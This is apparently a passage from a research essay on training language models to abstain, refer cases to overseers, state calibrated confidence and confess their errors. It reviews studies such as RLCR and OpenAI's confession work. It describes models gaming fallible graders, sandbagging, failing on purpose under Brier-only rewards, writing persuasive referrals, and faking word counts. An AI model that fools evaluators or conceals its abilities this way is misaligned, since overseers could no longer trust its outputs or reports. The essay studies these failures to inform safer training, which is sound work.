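The developer sets L according to how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. With L = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 83% with L = 5 and 99% with L = 100. If the developer could check every proof, a model that is right 30% of the time would do better to abstain at any L above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

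The reward for abstaining also changes the threshold. If that reward is s instead of 0, the model should answer when p > (L + s)/(1 + L), so it should abstain more often when s is positive and less often when s is negative.

The rule describes a model that knows its chances and maximises its reward. Training moves a model towards this behaviour by comparing each attempt in a group with the group's average score. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to do this. If a group of eight attempts has one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average with L = 1 is −0.375. The abstentions score 0, which is above the average, so they become likelier. At this L, an abstention scores above the average whenever fewer than half of the answers given are correct, which matches the rule's 50% threshold.

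### When the evaluator can be fooled

All of this assumes that somebody knows which answers are correct. The developer has only the judgments of the students, who approve 64% of the model's proofs. With L = 1, submitting a proof gives an average reward of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the model submits it, even though only 30% of its proofs are correct. Abstaining on every proof gives a higher average reward only if L exceeds 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8.

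A larger L doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model should abstain on some proofs and not on others. If a particular proof has a probability p of being correct, the students approve it with probability

f + p(t − f) = 0.55 + 0.30p,

and the model gains by submitting it when this exceeds L/(1 + L). Even a proof that is certainly wrong has a 55% chance of approval, so at any L below 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, the model gains by submitting proofs it could tell were wrong. A proof that is certainly right has an 85% chance, so at any L above 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, the model gains by withholding proofs it could tell were right. Only between those values does the reward encourage the model to submit its better proofs and hold back its worse ones. With a perfect evaluator, any L above 0 would do that.

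The developer can try to correct for the students' errors. Suppose the developer wants the model to submit proofs that are more likely right than wrong. The developer calculates that the students would approve a proof with p = 0.5 about 70% of the time, and so sets L to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But the audit of 200 proofs showed only that f probably lies between 0.47 and 0.63. With t at 0.85 and this L, the real threshold is 61% if f is 0.47 and 32% if f is 0.63.

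Training can also change f. In the earlier example, f rose to 0.70 once most of the model's wrong proofs rested on unjustified assumptions. With f at 0.70, the threshold for L = 2.3 falls to zero, so the penalty no longer deters wrong proofs.

### What the reward teaches when the answers are known

Explaining the penalty in the prompt doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this approach with 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical examination questions and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed abstention and stated a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, so at high penalties they would have scored better by never answering. Newer models may respond better to such prompts.

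Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, changing little except L. With L = 0, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With L = 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell to a few per cent. The results on competition mathematics were similar but less clear-cut. As L rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose to 34%. With L = 1, the model was wrong 6.25% of the time and got 87.6% of the problems right, barely fewer than with L = 0.

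A developer has to choose the penalty L before training. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on a range of penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the abstention rate varied by 34 percentage points.

Results on factual questions were similar. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used L = 1 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave the model search results. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When the reward treated abstentions as errors, the model stopped abstaining and got more answers right (60.3%), but also more wrong (39.5%). The difference was greatest on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer.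 The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of these, while the model trained without it answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on the correct answers. This raised its share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 71.1% when it had no search results to draw on. They suggest that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make assertions beyond its knowledge. If so, training the model on somebody else's proof of the conjecture might not have been an ideal correction either.

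### Constant abstention

Because abstaining is never penalized, training can produce a model that abstains on every question. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that this can happen suddenly. They trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on medical exam questions with four options. They varied the reward for abstaining and kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. The thresholds below follow from the formula.

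| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never has a reason to abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model did. Granite probably changed sharply because its accuracy was low. It was right 46.8% of the time before training, and a model that is right less than half the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best at the 50% threshold by never answering. Qwen started at 67.5%, so it would have lost more reward by never answering. The test set contained only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

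Mohamadi, Wang and Li saw the same collapse on logic puzzles at L = 20, where the threshold is 95%. At L = 10, the model came close to collapsing. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe an "abstention trap" early in training from which a model may not recover. At first, most of the groups of attempts that influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, an abstention always earns more than the average reward, so training pushes the model toward abstaining before its answers can improve. When they updated a model on batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question. All its attempts then earned the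 same reward, so learning stopped.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use the ordinary reward, which gives nothing for abstaining, so the model keeps trying to answer. The other half use a reward that depends on the whole group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is correct, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1. In the second stage, all the questions use this group-dependent reward. Mixing the two rewards in the first stage matters because a model trained only on the ordinary reward in that stage stopped abstaining altogether, which left no abstentions for the second stage to reinforce.

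On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this method with the Llama model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. The plain three-way reward got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. Gao and colleagues rate their method higher on a score that combines accuracy and errors, but which method is better for a developer depends on L. Their method adds 7.8 percentage points of correct answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times as bad as a correct one is good.

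The remedy would backfire if the students were the evaluators. Suppose all eight of the model's attempts at the open conjecture are wrong. If the students' errors were independent, they would approve at least one attempt with probability 1 − 0.45⁸, or 99.8%. The training procedure would then treat the problem as one the model can solve, and penalise the model for abstaining.

An evaluator that rejects too many correct answers can instead teach the model to abstain on nearly every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI judge in their training with a simple rule-based check, their model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and abstained on essentially all the rest. They attribute this to the check's cruder verdicts. The check may have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which amounts to a low t. With L = 1 and t below 0.5, even an answer that is certainly right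 loses reward on average, so the model gets the most reward by never answering.

### When the model never abstains

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces. Granite initially abstained on 0.03% of competition mathematics problems, and it never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25 for doing so. Jha and colleagues therefore started with supervised fine-tuning, replacing the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had been wrong. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 44.4% of problems, but its correct answers had fallen from 46.0% to 21.3%. Replacing a random 30% of the answers worked better, leaving 35% correct.

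Jha and colleagues think the main reason is the number of abstentions. After fine-tuning on its own errors, the model said "I don't know" about 60% of the time, compared with 30% after the random version, and it never recovered. The developer's simplest plan, turning every wrong proof into an example of abstention, risks the same result. If 70% of the model's proofs are wrong, 70% of the examples will teach the model to abstain. Jha and colleagues suggest keeping abstentions to 20% to 30% of the examples, though they haven't tested that with the model's own errors.

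Other rewards unintentionally suppress abstention. In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise a person from a face or voice and answer questions about them. The models should have abstained on some test questions because the person was missing from the material. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the score on answerable questions from 38.6% to 47.8% but cut correct abstentions from 22.6% to 7.2%, a drop that a developer testing only answerable questions would have missed.

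### Which methods need correct answers

The experiments with three-way rewards all checked the model's answers against an answer key. Two other methods train the model at least partly without one.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked the model's output against documents from the web. An AI judge gave the output a reward of 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it received the same reward as a correct answer. Only the usual penalty for departing from the original model kept the model from abstaining on every question. The researchers also stopped training if performance fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability. The method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers by 44.4% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 21.7% on a set of difficult science questions.

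Chen and colleagues found these documents by searching the web with what they call the ground-truth response to each prompt, which in their data seems to be a chatbot's earlier reply. The method therefore needs a reference response, although no person needs to have checked it. It also needs documents that cover the subject. Nearly every new proof of an open conjecture, for example, would earn full reward, because no document contradicts such a proof unless somebody has already published a counterexample to one of its steps.

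In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (August 2026), Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi train a model to abstain without using any judgement of correctness. The model answers each question, and they record the average log-probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. They then fine-tune it to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

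In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this measure of confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 73% and 86% of the time. Asaria and colleagues then compared their method with one that used an answer key to decide where the model should abstain. For the largest Llama model, 44.5% of answers were wrong before training. After training with their method, 16.4% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 14.9% for the method with the answer key. The two methods' confidence intervals overlapped for every model, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. The trained models also left many questions unanswered, and even the largest Llama model answered only 38% of them.

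The method can't detect wrong answers that the model is confident in. In the analysis of the method's failures, the models gave such answers to 36% of all questions. That analysis must have used a much looser cut-off than the main comparison, where the models answered too few questions to get that many wrong. Fine-tuning then trains the model to repeat these answers. They are also likely to include mistakes that the model learned from people, which the students are likely to miss as well.

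| Method | Reward for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | +1, 0, −L | An answer key |
| Wei and colleagues | +1, 0, −1 | An answer key and an AI judge |
| Jha and colleagues | +1, s, −1 | An answer key |
| Gao and colleagues | Depends on whether any attempt is correct | An answer key and an AI judge |
| Chen and colleagues | 1, 1, 0 | Relevant documents and an AI judge |
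| Asaria and colleagues | None (supervised fine-tuning) | The model's own token probabilities |

Only the last method could run on the open conjecture as it stands, and it probably wouldn't work well, because its measure of confidence suits answers a few words long. A forty-page proof might contain 20,000 tokens, most of them routine. If the model were much less sure of the 50 tokens that state lemma 14, lowering their average log-probability by 2, the average over the whole proof would fall by only 0.005. The developer could score each lemma separately, but would still need some graded proofs to set the cut-off.

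### The failures that people catch

The developer's original idea was to collect proofs that somebody has shown to be wrong and train the model to abstain in those cases. This requires no answer key, and every label is correct because a confirmed counterexample establishes the error. But the cases are not a representative sample of the model's failures.

In the earlier example, the students miss 30% of algebra errors and 80% of unjustified assumptions. Of every 1,000 proofs, 350 have an algebra error and 350 have an unjustified assumption, so the students catch 245 of the first kind and 70 of the second. If the model trains on these 315 cases, it gets 3.5 times as many examples of abstaining over algebra errors as over unjustified assumptions.

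Suppose the model learns to abstain whenever it would have made an algebra error, but otherwise behaves as before. It now submits 650 proofs, of which 300 are correct, so its accuracy rises from 30% to 46%. But the students approve 80% of the remaining wrong proofs, and 535 of the 650 submissions (82%) overall. If they judge the model by how often they find fault with its proofs, they will think it far more reliable than it is.

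The model might also learn something worse than a partial lesson, which is to abstain only when a reader would notice that it has no proof. Both this rule and the intended one, to abstain whenever it has no proof, fit every caught failure. They differ on the 385 wrong proofs that the students approved, and training will favour the bad rule if those proofs earn a reward or appear in the training data as good examples. A model that learned the bad rule would be another form of the human simulator, and one that is harder to notice, because a model that often admits ignorance looks honest.

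People also catch more errors when they check more closely. A reader may spend a week on a claimed proof of a famous conjecture and ten minutes on a minor result. Training on the errors readers find could then teach the model to be cautious about claimed proofs of famous conjectures but careless elsewhere.

The developer can fix this by choosing the cases before anyone knows which are failures, as in the audit of 200 proofs. The audit's most valuable examples for teaching the model when to abstain are the 77 wrong proofs that the students had approved, because ordinary review would have missed them. But these proofs are of settled theorems, so the developer still has to hope that the habit of abstaining carries over to open problems.

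### Ignorance or a skipped attempt

An abstention earns the same reward whether the model tried hard and failed or didn't try. Suppose that, with a long attempt, the model would have a 60% chance of proving a theorem. With L = 1 and a perfect evaluator, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should make it. If training also deducts 0.25 for long outputs, to save computing time, the expected reward falls to −0.05, and the model does better by immediately saying that it can't prove the theorem. The model could learn to do this without any intention to deceive.

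A model might also deliberately conceal an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. On a solvable problem, developers can detect unnecessary abstention by checking how well the model does when it has to answer. They can't do this for the open conjecture, because the model would give the same response whether it couldn't prove the conjecture or chose not to try.

The developer can reduce the risk by mixing in theorems that the model has already proved and penalising abstention on them. This works as long as the model can't distinguish these theorems from the others. The developer could also ask the model for a record of its attempt, such as the approaches it tried and where each failed. Faking an attempt would then take more work, but the evaluator must also judge the record, and the model could learn to write a convincing account of work it never did.

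Repeating a question when the model abstains is not a reliable remedy. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a puzzle each time their L = 1 model abstained, up to 64 times, its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The model could therefore sometimes solve most of the puzzles on which it had abstained. But wrong answers rose too, and telling them from correct ones required the answer key. An open conjecture has no answer key, so asking again until the model produces a proof would undo the training to abstain.

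### When to refer a case

Abstention leaves the problem unsolved, whereas referral passes it to an overseer. Research on learning to defer asks when this is worthwhile. In the simplest version, a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and asking the overseer counts as a loss of c. The model should refer a case when its own expected error is greater than the overseer's expected error plus the cost of asking:

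model's error > overseer's error + c.

Suppose a model's proofs are wrong 70% of the time, each error loses 1, and referring a proof to the overseer adds a loss c of 0.1. Letting a proof stand then loses 0.7 on average. Referring it loses 0.5 if the overseer errs 40% of the time, so the model should refer it, but 0.75 if the overseer errs 65% of the time, so the model should not. The two options break even when the overseer errs 60% of the time.

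The two overseers could be the same person. A mathematician who misjudges 40% of all the model's proofs may misjudge 65% of the ones it refers, because those are harder. The rule should use the error rate on referred cases, and a developer who uses the overall rate instead will train the model to refer too many cases.

In one of their mathematics experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues used other models as the overseers. They ordered five models from the most cautious (L = 10) to the least (L = 0), and each passed the problems it abstained on to the next. The last model almost never abstains and is right on about 89% of the full set of problems. Adding it to the other four raised correct answers from 88.54% to 89.97% of all problems and wrong answers from 6.86% to 9.96%, so it was right on only about a third of the problems that reached it.

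The model's own error also varies from case to case, so how much it has to refer depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones, not only on its overall accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied this with audits of hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They compared rules for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician, and looked for the rule that sent the fewest cases to clinicians while making 76% of the final verdicts correct. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

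A developer could train the model to follow the rule by rewarding correct proofs with 1, wrong proofs with 0, and referrals with the overseer's success rate minus a penalty for referring. For the better overseer, a referral's reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If grading is reliable, a proof gets only 0.3 on average, so the model would learn to refer. If the students grade the proofs, a proof gets 0.64 on average, and the model would learn never to refer, even to an overseer who is twice as likely as the model to be right.

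The rule also assumes that the model's proof stands unless somebody steps in, but the developer can instead set a mathematical proof aside. The students' verdicts are wrong 43% of the time, so asking them gives a loss of 0.53 once their time is counted. That is better than letting every proof stand, but setting every proof aside is wrong only 30% of the time and takes nobody's time. If losing a correct proof is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the students are worth asking only if they err less than 20% of the time. With t still at 0.85, f would have to be below about 0.22. For the open conjecture, then, abstaining may be better than referring the proof to whichever readers are available.

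### Reasons to refer to a less accurate overseer

An error rate applies to judgments made immediately with the material at hand, but an overseer can often take longer or seek more material. The students' figures come from a limited reading, whereas the reader who found the counterexample to lemma 14 took a week. If a proof can wait, the relevant error rate is the rate for an overseer who uses the time available, and it may be much lower.

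Overseers can also look for evidence that the model lacks. A mathematician might run a computer search for counterexamples, write to whoever proved the theorem that lemma 14 depends on, or remember an unpublished attempt that failed at the same point. In a medical audit, a clinician can examine the patient. Comparing how well the overseer and the model judge the same pages leaves out this additional evidence.

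Another reason to refer a case is that somebody has to answer for the consequences. If engineers want to base a security system on the theorem, people may reasonably want to keep that decision even if a model would get it right slightly more often. They can also change their minds more easily about a decision they made and understand. And a single model may run as thousands of copies that would all make the same mistake, whereas different overseers would probably make somewhat different ones. These reasons can justify a referral that the rule advises against, but they don't make the overseer's verdict more likely to be correct.

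### Overseers who cannot judge the referred case

The main objection to referral is that it may only move the error from the model to the overseer. If the model sends the students 100 wrong proofs, they approve 55. Those 55 are now harder to catch, because a colleague who sees that a person approved a proof will probably check it less carefully.

Referral can also raise f. The model usually writes the summary that the overseer reads first, and recommending a conclusion there makes the overseer more likely to agree with it. If training rewards the model when overseers accept its recommendations, it will learn to write persuasive referrals, just as it could learn to write persuasive proofs. A model that refers more cases may also get worse decisions on all of them, because an overseer with ten hours can spend an hour on each of ten proofs but only six minutes on each of a hundred. If the overseers'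 decisions then become labels for the next round of training, the model will be trained to treat their mistakes as correct.

The developer can avoid some of this by having overseers record their own view before they see the model's recommendation, limiting how many cases each one receives, and letting them answer "undecided". The "undecided" option matters most for the open conjecture, where an overseer who has to approve or reject is guessing. The developer should leave undecided cases out of the training data, or at most use them as examples of where to abstain.

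To test whether referral reduces errors or only shifts them to the overseers, the developer can add proofs of settled theorems to the overseers' queue without identifying them. These should be proofs that the model chose to refer, since the overseers' record on easier proofs is weak evidence of how they handle hard ones. If the overseers approve the wrong proofs about as often as the students did, the developer should treat the model's referrals as abstentions and leave the question open.

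## Train the model to state its confidence and report its own faults

Abstention and referral turn a model's doubt into a yes-or-no decision, and the developer has to fix the threshold before training. A model can instead submit its proof with an estimate of the probability that it is correct, and let the reader decide whether to use it. A mathematician looking for ideas might read a proof with a 20% chance of being correct, while an engineer might want 99%. The model can also describe what it thinks is wrong with the proof. Neither target requires anybody to write a correct proof, but training still requires a way to judge the probability or the report.

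### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the proofs to which it gives 30%, 30% should be correct, and the same should hold for every other number. If a is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, this means

P(a = 1 | q = v) = v for every v.

Researchers usually use the expected calibration error to measure how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. They group outputs by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that states 90% confidence in every proof and is right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6.

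A model that states 30% on every proof would have an error of zero, yet the reader would learn nothing about which proofs to trust. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes account of this as well. It is (q − a)², and lower is better. If a proof is correct with probability p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report q, and it is zero when q = p. With p = 0.3, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, stating 64% gives 0.33 and stating 90% gives 0.57. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between q and a, its average would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the model would do best by stating 0%.

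The Brier score also improves when a model can separate its good proofs from its bad ones. Suppose it can sort its 1,000 proofs into two groups of 500, with 50% of the proofs right in the first group and 10% in the second. Stating 50% confidence for each proof in the first group and 10% for each in the second gives an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for stating 30% throughout.

### When the evaluator supplies the outcome

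These calculations assume that somebody knows whether each proof is correct. If the developer uses the students' verdicts in place of a, the model scores best by reporting the probability that the students approve. For a model that cannot tell its proofs apart, that probability is 64%, although only 30% of its proofs are correct. Reporting 64% now gives a better average score (0.23) than reporting the true 30% (0.35), so training moves the model away from the true figure.

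For a particular proof, the best report is 0.55 + 0.30p, where p is the model's probability that the proof is correct. A model that is certain a proof is wrong should therefore state 55%. The developer would not notice the problem, because the students would approve 64% of the proofs marked 64%, so the model would look perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) list this among the limitations of their work in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, warning that errors in grading may affect a model's confidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that the share of answers an AI judge marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct, unless the judge is perfect. Its remedy, like the audit of 200 proofs, starts from cases that both people and the judge have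 graded.

The developer could use the audit's estimates of t and f to convert each stated number back:

p = (q − f)/(t − f).

This turns 64% into 30%, as it should, but f is uncertain. 64% would mean that the proof has a 45% chance of being correct if f is at the low end of its likely range (0.47), and a 5% chance if f is at the high end (0.63).

The formula also assumes that the students' errors depend only on whether a proof is correct, but the students miss more unjustified assumptions than algebra errors. If the model can recognise which mistake it has made, its best report is 30% for a proof with an algebra error, 80% for one with an unjustified assumption and 85% for a correct proof. The formula converts the 80% into 83%, even though a proof with an unjustified assumption is certainly wrong.

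It would be safer to train the stated confidence only on settled theorems, using the specialists' grades. The developer would then rely on calibration carrying over to open ones, and experiments on unfamiliar questions can partly test whether it does.

### Calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the usual reward for a correct answer with the Brier score:

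R = a − (q − a)².

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. When the model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating an honest probability for it.

Without the reward for correctness, the model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest attempt with p = 0.3 would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone, it learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets.

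They also tried keeping the reward for correctness and doubling the weight of the Brier score. In theory, the model can then expect a higher reward from failing on purpose whenever p, its chance of answering correctly, is below 50%. On reading questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy on the easy questions was 53.0%, compared with 62.7% after training on correctness alone. On the hard ones, it was 9.6%, compared with 21.0%. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. With Damani and colleagues' weighting, accuracy stayed close to what training on correctness alone achieved.

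A theorem in the same paper shows that RLCR's reward equals a weighted average of the three-way reward over every possible threshold, for a model that answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The stated confidence therefore determines, in effect, for each penalty L, whether the model would answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. A program checked each answer against a reference answer. They tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

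| | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on unfamiliar datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the unfamiliar datasets, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40, so training on correctness alone made calibration worse. RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Open conjectures probably differ more from settled theorems than trivia questions do from HotpotQA.

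The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out the analysis at test time raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also added up a model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question, which should total no more than 100%. After RLCR, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets. The developer could run this test on the open conjecture without ground truth by asking for a proof and a disproof. If the model gives 70% to each, at least one number is too high. Passing would prove little, because a model that had learned to predict the students' verdicts might also pass.

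### Later versions of the calibration reward

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how overconfident ordinary training makes a model. During training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from about 88% to over 98%, but the trained model got about 40% of the problems right.

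They argue that RLCR limits accuracy by combining accuracy and calibration in one reward, because in an overconfident model the weight changes that improve one partly oppose those that improve the other. In their tests, RLCR scored 32.8% on the AIME problems, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training. Their method applies one reward to the tokens of the answer and another to the tokens of the stated confidence. The target for the confidence is a mixture of whether the attempt was correct and the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were correct.

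This method scored 41.6% on the AIME problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139, so it improved accuracy much more than calibration. Tan and colleagues object that its penalty, the plain distance between the stated number and the target, is not a proper scoring rule. How much RLCR reduces accuracy is also uncertain. Damani and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 points on HotpotQA, while *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 2 to 3 points in mathematics and code.

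Separate rewards would also help the developer because they can come from different labels. The developer could train the model's stated confidence only on the specialists' grades, even if it had to train the proofs on the students' verdicts.

Fan and colleagues address a different weakness. Models that write their confidence as text tend to use a handful of values, such as 90% and 95%, and give the same values to right and wrong answers. They therefore reserve two tokens, H and L, and read the confidence from the model's probabilities for them:

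c = P(H)/(P(H) + P(L)).

Because c varies smoothly with the weights, training can reduce its squared error directly instead of working through a reward. On mathematics, this gave users 372 distinct confidence thresholds to choose from, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for Ma and colleagues' method. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 95.8% for Ma and colleagues' method. Finer confidence values would matter to a developer whose specialists can read only one proof in ten. In the code tests, Ma and colleagues' method gave its highest value to half of the answers, so it could not have picked out the best tenth.

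*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state two numbers, its confidence in its answer and its confidence in the reasoning behind it. On unfamiliar tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. Nothing in the training checks the reasoning, which is a problem for proofs, where the reasoning is the whole product. When the final answer is correct, the reward penalises any gap between the two numbers. A model that reached the right answer through a faulty argument would therefore lose reward if it reported high confidence in the answer but low confidence in the argument.

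All of these methods learn from reference answers or code tests. None of the experiments used an evaluator that approves half of the wrong answers, but all of the methods would need one like it to run on the open conjecture.

### How confessions work

A reader who sees a stated confidence of 30% has reason to doubt the proof but doesn't know which part to check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a four-step method for training a model to report what is wrong with its own output.

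1. The model answers a prompt, and an evaluator rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction and objective that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate AI judge scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and its coverage of the uncertainties.
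4. Training applies this score only to the confession. The answer keeps its own reward, whatever the confession reveals.

If the students approve the flawed proof, the model earns the full reward for it and can then earn a second reward by reporting that it never proved lemma 14. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues, who work on the method at OpenAI, compare this to a tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained.

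The objectives can include the developer's own policies. OpenAI hopes that confessions, together with other methods, will help ensure that its models report truthfully on what they did and follow policies such as its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. If a policy requires a model to express doubt, the model could confess that it failed to do so in a proof, even if nobody knows whether the proof is correct.

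OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating and making things up. OpenAI included confession training 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

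### Why honesty might earn more than a lie

A judge of confessions can be fooled, just like a judge of answers, but Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession can still be the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, an honest solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the evaluator, so the model earns more by cheating. When the model then has to confess, a denial may again fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can probably confirm this more than 50% of the time.

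A model may be unable to give an honest answer to a hard task, but it can honestly confess if it knows what it did wrong. Because a named fault is easier to confirm than to find, the judge doesn't have to be reliable overall, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

Whether the model gets more reward for admitting a fault than for denying it depends on the fault. Suppose the students judge the confessions, and accept a denial as often as they overlook the mistake it conceals. If the flawed proof contains an algebra error, they accept a denial 30% of the time, but they might accept an admission that names the line 95% of the time, because anyone can redo the algebra. If the proof contains an unjustified assumption, they accept a denial 80% of the time. They might accept an admission only 70% of the time if they don't see why the assumption needs justifying even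 after the model points it out, and the model would then get more reward for denying the fault.

OpenAI reports that confession training works without ground-truth labels, which makes it far more useful for open problems than calibration rewards. But it still needs a judge that can tell whether an admission is true. In the flawed proof, it would work best on mistakes that are as easy to confirm as the one in lemma 14.

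### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One was to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model exploited this, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words.

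During training, the weak judge rated the answers more and more favourably, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse, so the judge was missing more of the failures. The confessions got better, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the word limits. In the chef example, it reported that it had labelled its sentences with the required counts but had not met them.

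The experiment shows that a judge too weak to train good answers can sometimes train honest confessions. But the case was favourable, because the model's reasoning included the possibility that its counts were wrong, and the judge had little left to do once it was told which sentence to check. Nobody has shown the same effect for a fault that remains hard to judge after it is pointed out.

### What confessions miss

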